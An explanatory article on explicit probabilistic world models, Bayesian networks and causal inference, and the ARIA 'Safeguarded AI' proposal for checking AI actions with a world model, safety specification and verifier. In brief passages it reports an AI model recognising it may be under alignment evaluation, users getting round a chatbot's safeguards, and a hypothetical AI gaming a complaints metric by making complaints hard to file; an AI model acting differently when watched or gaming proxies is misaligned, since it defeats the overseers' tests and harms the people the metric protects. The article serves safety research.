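# Can explicit probabilistic world models make AI decisions verifiable and overseeable?

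## What an explicit probabilistic world model is

An explicit probabilistic world model describes how some part of the world responds to actions, in a form that both people and programs can read. It lists the things that can vary (a patient's condition, the position of a valve, the season of the year), states which ones depend directly on which others, and gives probabilities for each dependence. The best-known kind is the Bayesian network, which dates from the 1980s and has long been used in medical and industrial diagnosis.

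More recently, AI safety researchers have proposed using world models to check the behaviour of AI systems. Most current systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and developers judge them safe mainly by testing them, which can miss problems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed pairing an AI system with a world model, a formal statement of acceptable outcomes, and a procedure that checks the system's behaviour against both. They point out that without a world model, a checker can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs. It could enforce a rule against recommending more than 50 milligrams of a drug, but not a rule against recommending a dose that will probably kill the patient, because that rule concerns what happens after the output.

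### Bayesian networks

Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, defines a Bayesian network as a graph together with a set of local probability distributions. Each node of the graph is a variable, and arrows run between nodes without ever forming a loop. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents. When the variables take a limited number of values, each local distribution is a table, with one row for every combination of the parents' values. Multiplying the right entries gives the joint distribution, meaning the probability of every complete combination of values:

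P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A small example comes from Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 1995. The season affects whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. So the joint distribution is

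P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

The season has four values and every other variable is yes or no, which makes 64 combinations. Listing their probabilities would take 63 numbers, since the last follows from the fact that they sum to one. The five tables need only 17, because the graph leaves out some of the possible arrows. For example, leaving out an arrow from season to slippery means assuming that the season makes pavements slippery only by making them wet. Fallen leaves can make a dry pavement slippery in autumn, so someone who disagrees with this assumption can point to the missing arrow.

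Drawing arrows from causes to effects helps keep the graph sparse. Any ordering of the variables works in principle, but a careless one can add many unnecessary arrows. Heckerman gives the example of a network for detecting credit-card fraud, with variables for fraud, a recent petrol purchase, a recent jewellery purchase, and the cardholder's age and sex. Starting from fraud and the cardholder gives a sparse graph, while starting from the purchases and working back to fraud connects every variable to every other. People also find it easier to state what causes what than to state which variables are statistically independent, so causal arrows are the natural way to encode human knowledge.

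A bank wants to know the probability of fraud given this customer's purchases, but the tables don't list it. A program has to compute it from them, a process known as inference. The entries in the tables can be measured frequencies or degrees of belief, which an expert can supply even for an event that has never happened. Degrees of belief are useful where data are scarce, but a risk of one in a thousand computed from them is only as reliable as the beliefs.

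### Probabilistic programs

A fixed set of tables is awkward when the number of variables is uncertain. An outbreak may infect three people or three thousand, so nobody knows in advance how many nodes the model needs. Probabilistic programs can handle this. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes them as ordinary programs with two added commands, one that draws a value at random and one that conditions on an observation. Each run produces one possible course of events, and many runs approximate the whole distribution.

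If the programming language forbids functions that call themselves or take other functions as inputs, every program makes a finite number of random choices, and a compiler can turn it into a graph much like a Bayesian network. Without this restriction, a program can describe outbreaks of any size, or a process that writes other programs. But then no one can lay out the full graph beforehand, and inference has to work by running the program repeatedly.

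Here is a model written as a three-line program, with invented numbers. The first line makes a patient's illness severe with probability 30%, and otherwise mild. The second determines whether doctors treat the patient, which they do in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The third determines whether the patient dies. The death rate in severe cases is 30% with treatment and 50% without; in mild cases it is 5% with treatment and 10% without. As a Bayesian network, the same model has three nodes, with arrows from severity to both treatment and death, and from treatment to death.

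### Observing and intervening

For every 1,000 patients the model gives these expected counts.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (300) | 240 | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| Mild (700) | 140 | 7 | 560 | 56 |
| All (1,000) | 380 | 79 (20.8%) | 620 | 86 (13.9%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate in both severe and mild cases, but someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it kills people. That row is misleading because doctors gave the treatment mostly to the patients who were most likely to die. Severe cases made up 63% of the treated patients and about 10% of the untreated. Severity is what Galles and Pearl call a confounder, something that prompts the action and also affects the outcome.

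The decision depends on what the death rate would be if the hospital treated everyone, whatever their condition. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first presented in 1994, writes this rate as P(death | do(treat)) to distinguish it from P(death | treated), the rate among people who happened to get treatment. Ordinary probability theory has no notation for this difference. Pearl gives the example of a barometer. A low reading is evidence of a storm, but forcing the needle down to the same value is not. Conditioning on "the barometer reads low" would treat the two cases alike.

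Pearl's solution is to regard each variable as the product of its own mechanism. An intervention overrides one mechanism and leaves the rest as they were. In the product formula this means deleting one factor, here P(treatment | severity), and fixing treatment at the chosen value. What remains is an average over severity in the whole population:

P(death | do(treat)) = 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 12.5%

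P(death | do(not treat)) = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 22%

So treating everyone rather than no one would save 95 lives per thousand, even though treated patients died more often in the raw records. In the program version, we observe treatment by running the program many times and discarding the runs in which the patient went untreated. We intervene by rewriting line two so that it always treats, and we keep every run.

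These answers depend on the direction of an arrow in the network. Suppose that "severity" was assessed the day after treatment, and that the treatment made people sicker. A network with the arrow running from treatment to severity can reproduce every cell of the table exactly, and it gives a death rate under do(treat) of 20.8%. More records of the same kind could never show which network is right, but knowing whether severity was assessed before or after treatment could. A related problem is that nobody can average over severity if it wasn't recorded, though Galles and Pearl give a test on the graph for whether other measured variables can be used instead. A causal model therefore contains claims that the data alone do not supply, and one reason to make the model explicit is that people can then see and dispute those claims.

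### How this differs from a neural network that predicts

The phrase "world model" now more often refers to something other than an explicit probabilistic model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what the term means, but observes that the learned models now dominant in AI all predict what will happen next from what has been observed. For example, a video model predicts the next frame, and a language model predicts the next word.

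A network trained to continue the invented hospital's records without seeing severity would predict a 20.8% death rate for treated patients. That prediction is correct for the records, but it is misleading as advice on whether to treat, because it makes a helpful treatment look harmful. If the same network also saw the severity of each case, it would predict death rates of 30% with treatment and 50% without it for severe cases, and 5% and 10% for mild ones, which is the right comparison. A neural network can therefore make the right comparison, but training for prediction does not single out severity as the variable to hold fixed, and a user cannot easily tell from the outside whether the network has done so.

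Measuring a model's accuracy will not reveal the problem either. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with good prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients it would help most. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors even better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing and so was no use for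 making decisions.

Many learned world models do take actions as inputs. A robot's model, for example, may predict what the camera will show if the arm moves left. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such models and identifies several safety problems. Models that compress the scene into an internal code may lose information about a hazard or store it in a form that is hard to audit. Models that learn only what helps with a task can drop facts that matter for safety but not for the task. Models that generate video can produce convincing footage that gets the physics or the causes wrong. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a robot's internal state loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it.

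*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that such models leave out information needed to assess safety. A driving model may have learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to the risk when visibility gets worse, under which assumptions, and at what point the car should stop relying on them. Those assumptions and limits usually sit outside the learned model. This doesn't rule out a hybrid. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn a predictive model and build a symbolic abstraction of it as they go, so that formal analysis can work on the abstraction. The usefulness of that analysis depends largely on how closely the abstraction matches the model driving the agent's behaviour.

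### What "verifiable" and "overseeable" mean

As used here, a decision is verifiable if it comes with a stated bound that a third party can check. For example, someone might claim that treating every patient keeps the death rate below 15%. An auditor who has the tables can redo the sum, get 12.5%, and accept the claim without trusting whoever made it or knowing how they arrived at the policy. Real cases need longer arguments, but these are still easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. A proof may take enormous effort to discover, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, and the people relying on the result need to understand only that code.

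However, the auditor has checked only a statement about the model. If the true death rate of severe patients under treatment is 40% and not 30%, treating everyone gives 15.5%, so the bound is false even though the arithmetic is correct.

A decision is overseeable if people can find what drives it, understand it, and change it. A doctor who doubts the 30% figure can locate it, ask where it came from, put in 40% and see whether the recommendation changes. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) gives a real example. In the mid-1990s researchers trained several systems to predict the risk of death from pneumonia, and one that learned readable rules concluded that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was really in the data, because doctors regarded asthmatics with pneumonia as being in great danger, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care, so more of them survived. A system that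 used the rule to decide on admissions might have sent them home. The researchers reasoned that their neural network had probably learned the same pattern, along with others nobody had spotted, so they used a simpler statistical model instead. The readable system still made the mistake, but its rule could be noticed by someone who knew enough medicine to find it absurd.

Neither property implies the other. A program could certify a bound relative to a model so large that nobody has read it. A one-page model that everyone understands might still support no useful bound, because its numbers are too uncertain.

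To get both for an AI system acting in the world, five things have to work:

1. Someone has to obtain the model, with its variables, arrows and numbers. A yes-or-no variable with 20 yes-or-no causes needs a table of more than a million rows, which no expert will fill in. There are shortcuts, such as the noisy-OR rule, which needs one probability per cause, but they add assumptions of their own.
2. A computer has to compute with it, fast enough to be of use. Three variables take a line of arithmetic, and a large network with many interlocking paths may take longer than anyone can wait.
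3. The checking procedure has to prove a bound on harm that covers long sequences of actions in many circumstances, and not just a single choice about a single treatment.
4. The bound has to survive model error, whether the error is a wrong number, a reversed arrow or a variable that nobody thought to include.
5. People have to be able to inspect the model and correct it, and they have to catch the mistakes that matter when they do.

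## How a world model, a safety specification and a verifier would work together

Tests of an AI system cover only the situations somebody thought to try. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day. Capable systems may also act differently when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Dalrymple and colleagues want a guarantee that also covers untested situations, and they use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for approaches that might provide one.

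### What the definition requires

A Guaranteed Safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce between them. The definition sets a condition for each:

- The specification has to express how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This can be a proof, an upper bound on a probability, or an estimate that is sure to approach the right answer as computing time grows.
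- The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should allow for more than will really happen, never less.

In the mathematical version, a policy π is a rule that picks the next action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because people may be unwilling to assign probabilities to some things. The specification ψ gives each policy in a given world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a fatal accident. The verifier V computes or estimates that score and returns a range for it. The system qualifies if the range falls within permitted limits.

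The guarantee would hold even if nobody understood how the AI was built or how it works inside, because people have to trust only the world model, the specification and the verifier. That helps only if these are easier to understand than the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues think they often will be, just as the rules of chess, which fit on a page, are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. But they accept that in some domains it may be easier to make the AI's own policy readable and prove things about it directly.

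### One action, from proposal to execution

In 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, invited teams to build a working version. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), describes a system that estimates the probability that an action will violate the specification and rejects the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The following small example, with invented numbers, shows how this might work.

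An AI system manages a town's battery, which holds 40 megawatt-hours. A single power line supplies the town. If the line fails, the battery has to power the town until engineers repair it. On a stormy evening when electricity prices are high, the AI proposes selling half the stored energy.

The specification is that the probability of the town losing power tonight must be no more than 10 in 10,000.

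According to the world model, the line has a 0.4% chance of failing tonight. If it fails, the repair has a 40% chance of taking longer than 2 hours, a 20% chance of taking longer than 2.5 hours, and a 15% chance of taking longer than 3 hours. The town will use between 8 and 10 megawatts. The model assigns no probabilities within that range because the engineers who wrote it didn't want to guess how people use electricity in a storm. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and it means the guarantee has to hold for every value in the range.

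The verifier now calculates the probability of a blackout. After the sale, 20 megawatt-hours remain. At 10 megawatts they last 2 hours, so the probability is 0.4% × 40%, or 16 in 10,000. At 8 megawatts they last 2.5 hours, so the probability is 0.4% × 20%, or 8 in 10,000. Part of the resulting range, 8 to 16 in 10,000, is over the limit, so the verifier rejects the sale.

The verifier can also return the case that broke the limit, which was high demand and a repair of more than two hours. The AI uses this to revise its plan and proposes selling a quarter of the stored energy. The remaining 30 megawatt-hours last at least 3 hours, so the probability of a blackout is at most 0.4% × 15%, or 6 in 10,000. The verifier approves this sale and the certificate consists of that one-line calculation and its inputs.

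The system still needs monitoring after approval, because the evening may go in a way the model doesn't allow. If demand reaches 11 megawatts, the bound no longer applies. A runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model, would detect this and switch to a backup policy, which might stop all sales. Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup because switching the AI off can be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car in traffic. ARIA asked for backup policies that would stay safe in more kinds of situations, even though they would perform somewhat worse. The guarantee also expires in the morning, so the system needs a new one each day, but short guarantees are easier to prove.

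The rule "never sell more than half the battery", like a cap on a drug dose, needs no world model, but it would have allowed the first proposal. On a calm night, when the line has a 0.1% chance of failing, the same sale carries a risk of at most 4 in 10,000, so there is no reason to forbid it. The output is identical on both nights, and only the state of the line differs. A cap low enough for the worst storm would be safe without a model, but it would leave the battery mostly unused all year.

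The specification also determines how detailed the model has to be. The model must be able to represent the town losing power, so it needs to include a line, a repair time and a level of charge. It doesn't need to include what people do with their electricity. A rule that no patient on a home ventilator may lose power would require a different and larger model.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column below applies their ranking to the battery.

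| Level | World model | In the battery example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data carry the assumptions | Selling half did no harm on the evenings in the records |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | A neural network generates plausible evenings |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people test against models of their own | Many candidate models of the line and its repairs, each with a probability |
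| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Engineers have read every arrow and number |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | The risk of failure follows from the physics of wind and steel |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A cap on sales can pass, but a limit on blackouts cannot |

Level 5 is the best option for some purposes, but few statements about outcomes are true in every possible world. Level 4 relies on physicists' best theories, which are extremely accurate in the conditions where most machines operate, but using them to model anything the size of a power line would take an immense amount of computing. For most uses of AI outside engineering, the realistic candidates are levels 2 and 3.

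At level 2, a machine-learning system generates many possible causal models and assigns each a probability based on the data. There may be far too many models for anyone to read, so people test the collection by checking how much probability the system assigns to a model that scientists have already worked out. Suppose the town's engineers have long believed that storms both bring the line down and slow the repairs, because crews can't climb in high wind. If the system assigns almost no probability to any model of this kind, then either something went wrong in the learning or the engineers are mistaken, and the town should find out which before it sells any electricity.

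This test is good at catching a system that has dismissed something experts take seriously, but much worse at catching one that believes nonsense. A system might give the engineers' model 20% and spread the other 80% over models in which repairs never take more than an hour. Whether it passes depends on how much probability counts as sufficient, which the definition doesn't specify. How much the nonsense matters then depends on whether the verifier averages over the models or pays special attention to the ones that predict disaster, as in the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal. The test also requires a good human model for comparison, so it is weakest in domains where people have failed to make one. Level 2 would be most useful in those domains, because that is where people most want a machine to learn the model.

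At level 3 the experts read the model itself, though a machine may still have written it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, which could count as level 2 or level 3 depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Reading can catch errors that comparison would miss. An engineer who sees that 15% of repairs take longer than three hours can ask whether the figure comes from storm repairs or from all repairs. If it comes from all repairs, it is probably too low for tonight, and the approved sale may have been a mistake. A level 2 test could easily miss this error because the model's structure is exactly what the engineers expect.

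Auditing takes more work as the model grows. A model of one battery takes an afternoon to audit. A model that includes people is harder, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can describe human behaviour in a way that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest leaving human behaviour open within a range, as the engineers did with demand. This keeps the model short enough to audit. But the guarantee has to hold for the worst behaviour in the range, so the system will reject actions that would usually have been fine. If the engineers had been confident that demand would stay at 8 megawatts, the AI could have sold half the battery. If the range is wide enough, the system may be unable to do anything useful.

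One system can use models of different levels, such as a level 4 model of the battery's electronics and a much weaker model for forecasting electricity prices. This is sensible engineering, but if the bound on harm depends on the forecast, the bound is no more reliable than the forecast.

### Specifications, and why "harm" is hard to define

Safety specifications have their own ranking, from 0 to 7. Level 0 means having no specification. At level 1 a panel of people judges whether the system is safe, and at level 2 a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties, like the limit on blackouts. At level 4 the rules are in formal logic but depend on neural networks to recognise things such as pedestrians. At level 5 an AI writes the specification in parts and people audit each part. Level 6 is a hand-written specification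 that covers safety comprehensively, and level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context.

Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications and prove, for example, that a robot is unlikely to hit anything or that a drone will stay inside a safe region. This is harder when the system's job has no clear boundaries. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs an extremely detailed world model, because whether it is harmful to advise someone to stop taking a drug depends on their illness, their other drugs and what they do next. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Even when people know all the facts, they disagree about whether some cases count as harm.

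Whether an action caused harm also depends on what would have happened without it. A patient who dies after treatment may have been harmed by it, or may have lived a month longer because of it. ARIA's later plans for its programme therefore limit the probability of a bad outcome relative to the system doing nothing. This works for the patient but less well for an AI that dispatches ambulances, because leaving everyone waiting would not count as harm.

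Dalrymple and colleagues warn that measures which usually accompany harm, such as the number of complaints, tend to fail as substitutes for it when a capable system optimises against them. An AI that has to keep complaints low might make them difficult to file. Learning the specification from human judgements also has problems. Even unlimited data usually fit many different accounts of what people want, and the learned result is typically another neural network that nobody can read.

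They reply that most approaches to AI safety have to state formally what the system should aim for, which is fair but doesn't make the difficulty smaller. Two of their other points are more useful in practice. The first is that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to state. The second is that a specification, unlike an unlimited reward, has to be something the system can satisfy completely. A system can always try to get more of an unlimited reward, so it always has an incentive to look for loopholes. With a specification that limits the risk of a blackout, the AI gains nothing by pushing the risk further below the limit.

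### From the Open Agency Architecture to ARIA

Dalrymple sketched an early version of the idea in December 2022, in the online post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He proposed that AI systems help people build a formal model of the world and state what they want in terms of it. Any plan would then have to pass a formal check inside the model before anyone carried it out.

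Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who later joined Dalrymple on the 2024 paper, started from the hardware in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), because attackers have broken formally verified software by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips that run it. They would first prove from physics that each simple component, such as a sensor or memory, does its job or reveals tampering, and then build larger systems out of those components. Some of their applications, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in permitted places, need hardly any world model.

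ARIA gave Dalrymple the chance to try the idea by making him director of a £59 million programme. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits when they did jobs such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. The programme had three parts. The first would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would develop the machine learning, with £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to train AI systems to help experts write world models, to reason with the models, to verify actions and to produce safe policies. The third would apply the tools and AI systems to real industries, with pilots or finished products by the end of 2027.

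ARIA also hoped that a working gatekeeper would help build political agreement that powerful AI should be used only with checks of this kind. Certificates suit such an agreement because countries or companies that distrust each other can each run the checker themselves.

The machine-learning part never got beyond planning grants. In the November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published by ARIA, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA stopped the selection and moved the £18 million to the tools.

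ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for industrial applications, though the first-round projects could finish. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, these applications were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat. ARIA had assumed that companies might not make the riskiest models openly available, but it now considers that assumption false. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

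In *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann puts cybersecurity first. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and turns instead to making society more resilient, for example by hardening the software that power grids and water systems depend on. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure. World models remain in the plan, and the tools should let people combine many kinds of model in a common language, including models with quantities that nobody can assign a probability to. The programme is to expand to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. For climate science and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. That is a large concession, because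 a consistent model can still be wrong about what an action will do.

ARIA changed course because AI was advancing faster than the programme and because the politics looked worse, not because the framework had failed a test. But the programme had not yet shown that a gatekeeper works in a complicated physical setting, and the pilots that might have shown this lost their next round of funding.

### What the application teams have reported

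ARIA funded nine first-round application teams. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One aims to provide quantitative guarantees for AI that automates business processes. The other aims to write safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Grid operators have been reluctant to adopt such AI without guarantees.

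A team led by HASH, a software start-up, is working on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses. HASH's chief executive writes in a blog post, *Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026), that the company is developing and testing systems with industrial partners, and that he hopes to add probabilistic proofs of safety to its platform. The team has therefore made progress on obtaining models, but neither account gives a bound on harm for a working supply chain or any figures on how such a bound performed in use.

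Outside the programme's applications, Dalrymple's bet on AI progress looks good so far, at least for proofs about software. Ammann notes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, once took about 27 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its Claude models had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The following month, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved several key security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and a small program checked them all.

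Those proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the security properties and describe how the processor carries out each instruction. The processor description serves as the world model. It is unusually easy to get right because the processor's designers decided what every instruction does and wrote it down, whereas nobody has a comparable specification for storms and repair crews. The world models in Dalrymple and colleagues' examples vary just as widely in difficulty. An AI that translates computer code needs a list of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do, while an AI that diagnoses disease needs a model of the human body. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity moved its programme towards the easier end of that range. Vilkinsons observes that, under its new thesis, the programme has stepped back from using machine learning to build world models,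 which his company is continuing to work on by itself.

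## Getting the structure and the probabilities from experts

The traditional way to build a Bayesian network is to interview experts on the subject. The builders and experts choose the variables, draw the arrows between them, and fill in the probability tables. They then run the network on cases with known answers. When it gets a case wrong, they look for a missing arrow or an incorrect probability.

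Choosing the variables can be difficult because experts may use the same word for different things. Pathfinder, a program begun in 1983, helps pathologists identify lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) report in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* that one expert called a certain abnormal cell "rare" if a tissue section contained one to five of them, while another allowed up to ten. A probability for "rare" means little until they agree on a definition. Four experts argued over each definition, and the project's lead pathologist, Bharat Nathwani, decided when they couldn't agree.

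Experts usually find it easier to draw a network's arrows than to estimate its probabilities. It also matters which probabilities they are asked for. Doctors prefer to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom, which is fairly stable. The probability of the disease given the symptom also depends on how common the disease and the symptom's other possible causes are. If the arrows run from causes to effects, doctors can supply the estimates they prefer, and the network can compute the probability of the disease from them.

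### Noisy-OR

Every extra yes-or-no parent doubles the size of a variable's probability table. If a yes-or-no variable has ten such parents, the expert has to give a probability for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of causes. Experts will never have seen many of these combinations. Woudenberg, Van Der Gaag and Rademaker (2015), in *An intercausal cancellation model for Bayesian-network engineering*, note that experts find such compound conditions hard to envision, which is one reason engineers use noisy-OR.

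Noisy-OR asks for one number per cause, the probability that this cause alone would produce the effect. It usually adds a background term, p₀, for all the causes that the model leaves out. The effect is absent only if every cause fails to produce it, so:

P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

where the product includes only the causes that are present. Ten causes and a background term need 11 numbers. Suppose that flu has an 80% chance of causing a fever, an ear infection has a 50% chance, and the background term is 2%. Someone with both illnesses avoids a fever with probability 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 9.8%, so the probability of fever is 90.2%.

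*Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013, first published in 1994) gives the two assumptions behind the rule. Each cause must be able to produce the effect by itself, and its chance of doing so must not depend on which other causes are present. The first assumption fails for fuel and a spark. Neither starts a fire alone, so noisy-OR would treat a fire as no more likely with both than with neither. The second would fail if two sedatives each had a 1% chance of stopping a patient's breathing, but a 20% chance when combined. Noisy-OR would put the combined risk at about 2%, a tenth of the true figure. It also fails when one cause counteracts another, as an antidote does, and Woudenberg and colleagues developed a separate rule for causes that cancel.

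The noisy-OR rule works well in some cases. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013), a 1987 paper, describes a network for diagnosing problems in apple trees. The builders had already obtained all eight probabilities for one variable with three causes, and noisy-OR gave almost the same table. For another variable, an extended version of the rule replaced 54 numbers with 10. However, the comparison was with an expert's judgement, not with orchard records.

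*Propagation effects of model-calculated probability values in Bayesian networks* (Woudenberg and van der Gaag, 2015) shows mathematically that careless use of noisy-OR can make a network's output probabilities unreliable, although under some conditions the rule does little damage even when its assumptions are false. Builders often just hope that those conditions hold. For example, *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) accepts that causes of disease probably interact, but assumes that noisy-OR is still a good approximation. That may be reasonable for diagnosis, but it is riskier for a bound on harm, because the model then needs to represent dangerous combinations of causes. It would be safer to use full probability tables for the few variables that lead directly to harm, and noisy-OR for the rest.

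### Pathfinder

Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and over 100 tissue features. Few general pathologists know the field well. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study in which specialists had to change general pathologists' diagnoses of certain lymph-node diseases in as many as 65% of cases.

The first version used if-then rules. It ignored uncertainty and annoyed Nathwani with irrelevant questions. The next version used Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability for combining evidence. The researchers then replaced this with a simple probabilistic model without telling Nathwani, and he excitedly said the program had become much more accurate. A later formal study found that the simple model matched the expert more often than Dempster–Shafer theory did.

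Features can be correlated even among patients with the same disease. In some diseases, for instance, an abundance of follicles (round clusters of cells) makes it much more likely that the channels between them have been destroyed. The simple model treats features as independent once the disease is known, so it counts some of the evidence twice. The researchers therefore built a full network with arrows between features.

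Two shortcuts made this practical. The builders drew many small graphs, each for telling similar diseases apart, and a program merged them into one large graph. For each feature, the expert also grouped diseases that shared the same probabilities, so one answer could fill many entries. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared the two versions on 53 cases.

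| | Simple model | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| Total time to build | about 48 hours | about 85 hours |
| Time spent on the graph | none | 35 hours |
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Expert's average rating of the output, out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases where the best diagnosis matched the expert's | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
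| Average loss to the patient, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The full network contains more than four times as many probabilities, but the expert had to supply fewer of them. He gave about one every ten seconds.

The extra arrows also improved the expert's probabilities. Heckerman and Nathwani examined the 12 cases in which the full network did much better than the simple model. The slide showed features that depended on each other in only three of them. In five, the benefit came from asking the expert easier questions. For the simple model, he had to say what colour the cytoplasm of large cells would be in a given disease, which meant averaging over several kinds of cell in his head. For the full network, he said which kinds of cell were likely and then gave the colour for each kind.

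A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. To put all mistakes on this scale, the researchers asked the expert what risk of death he would accept to avoid each kind of misdiagnosis. All of the simple model's loss came from the six cases it got wrong, at about 3,000 micromorts each, or a 0.3% chance of death. The expert valued a micromort at $20, so averaged over all patients, the full network was worth about $6,000 per patient, and the extra work paid for itself after three patients. But the evidence for this result is fairly weak because it depends on only six cases. Heckerman and Nathwani calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

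A bigger problem is that the expert who supplied the probabilities also supplied the "correct" answers, based on a list of features that another pathologist had reported. So the network reproduced his judgement in 50 of 53 cases, which doesn't show that it found the true disease. Heckerman and Nathwani chose this method because a non-specialist misreads so many features that the errors hide any difference between the two versions. But people who use such a program misread features too. In *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology* (Nathwani, 1997), 19 pathologists who diagnosed slides themselves were right 40% of the time with Pathfinder and 32% without it.

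In 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a version of Pathfinder called Intellipath, which came with a library of images to help users recognise features. By 1992 about 200 pathologists were using it, and the developers had built similar systems for other tissues, including breast, bone and skin.

Pathfinder's developers chose not to let it recommend a diagnosis because the best recommendation depends on how bad each mistake would be, and replacing one patient's preferences with another's could change it significantly. The program instead gave probabilities and suggested what to look at next, and those suggestions depended much less on preferences. A system that has to act can't leave the decision to someone else, so it needs numbers for how likely the outcomes are, and either numbers for how bad they are or a limit on their probability.

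### The oesophageal cancer network

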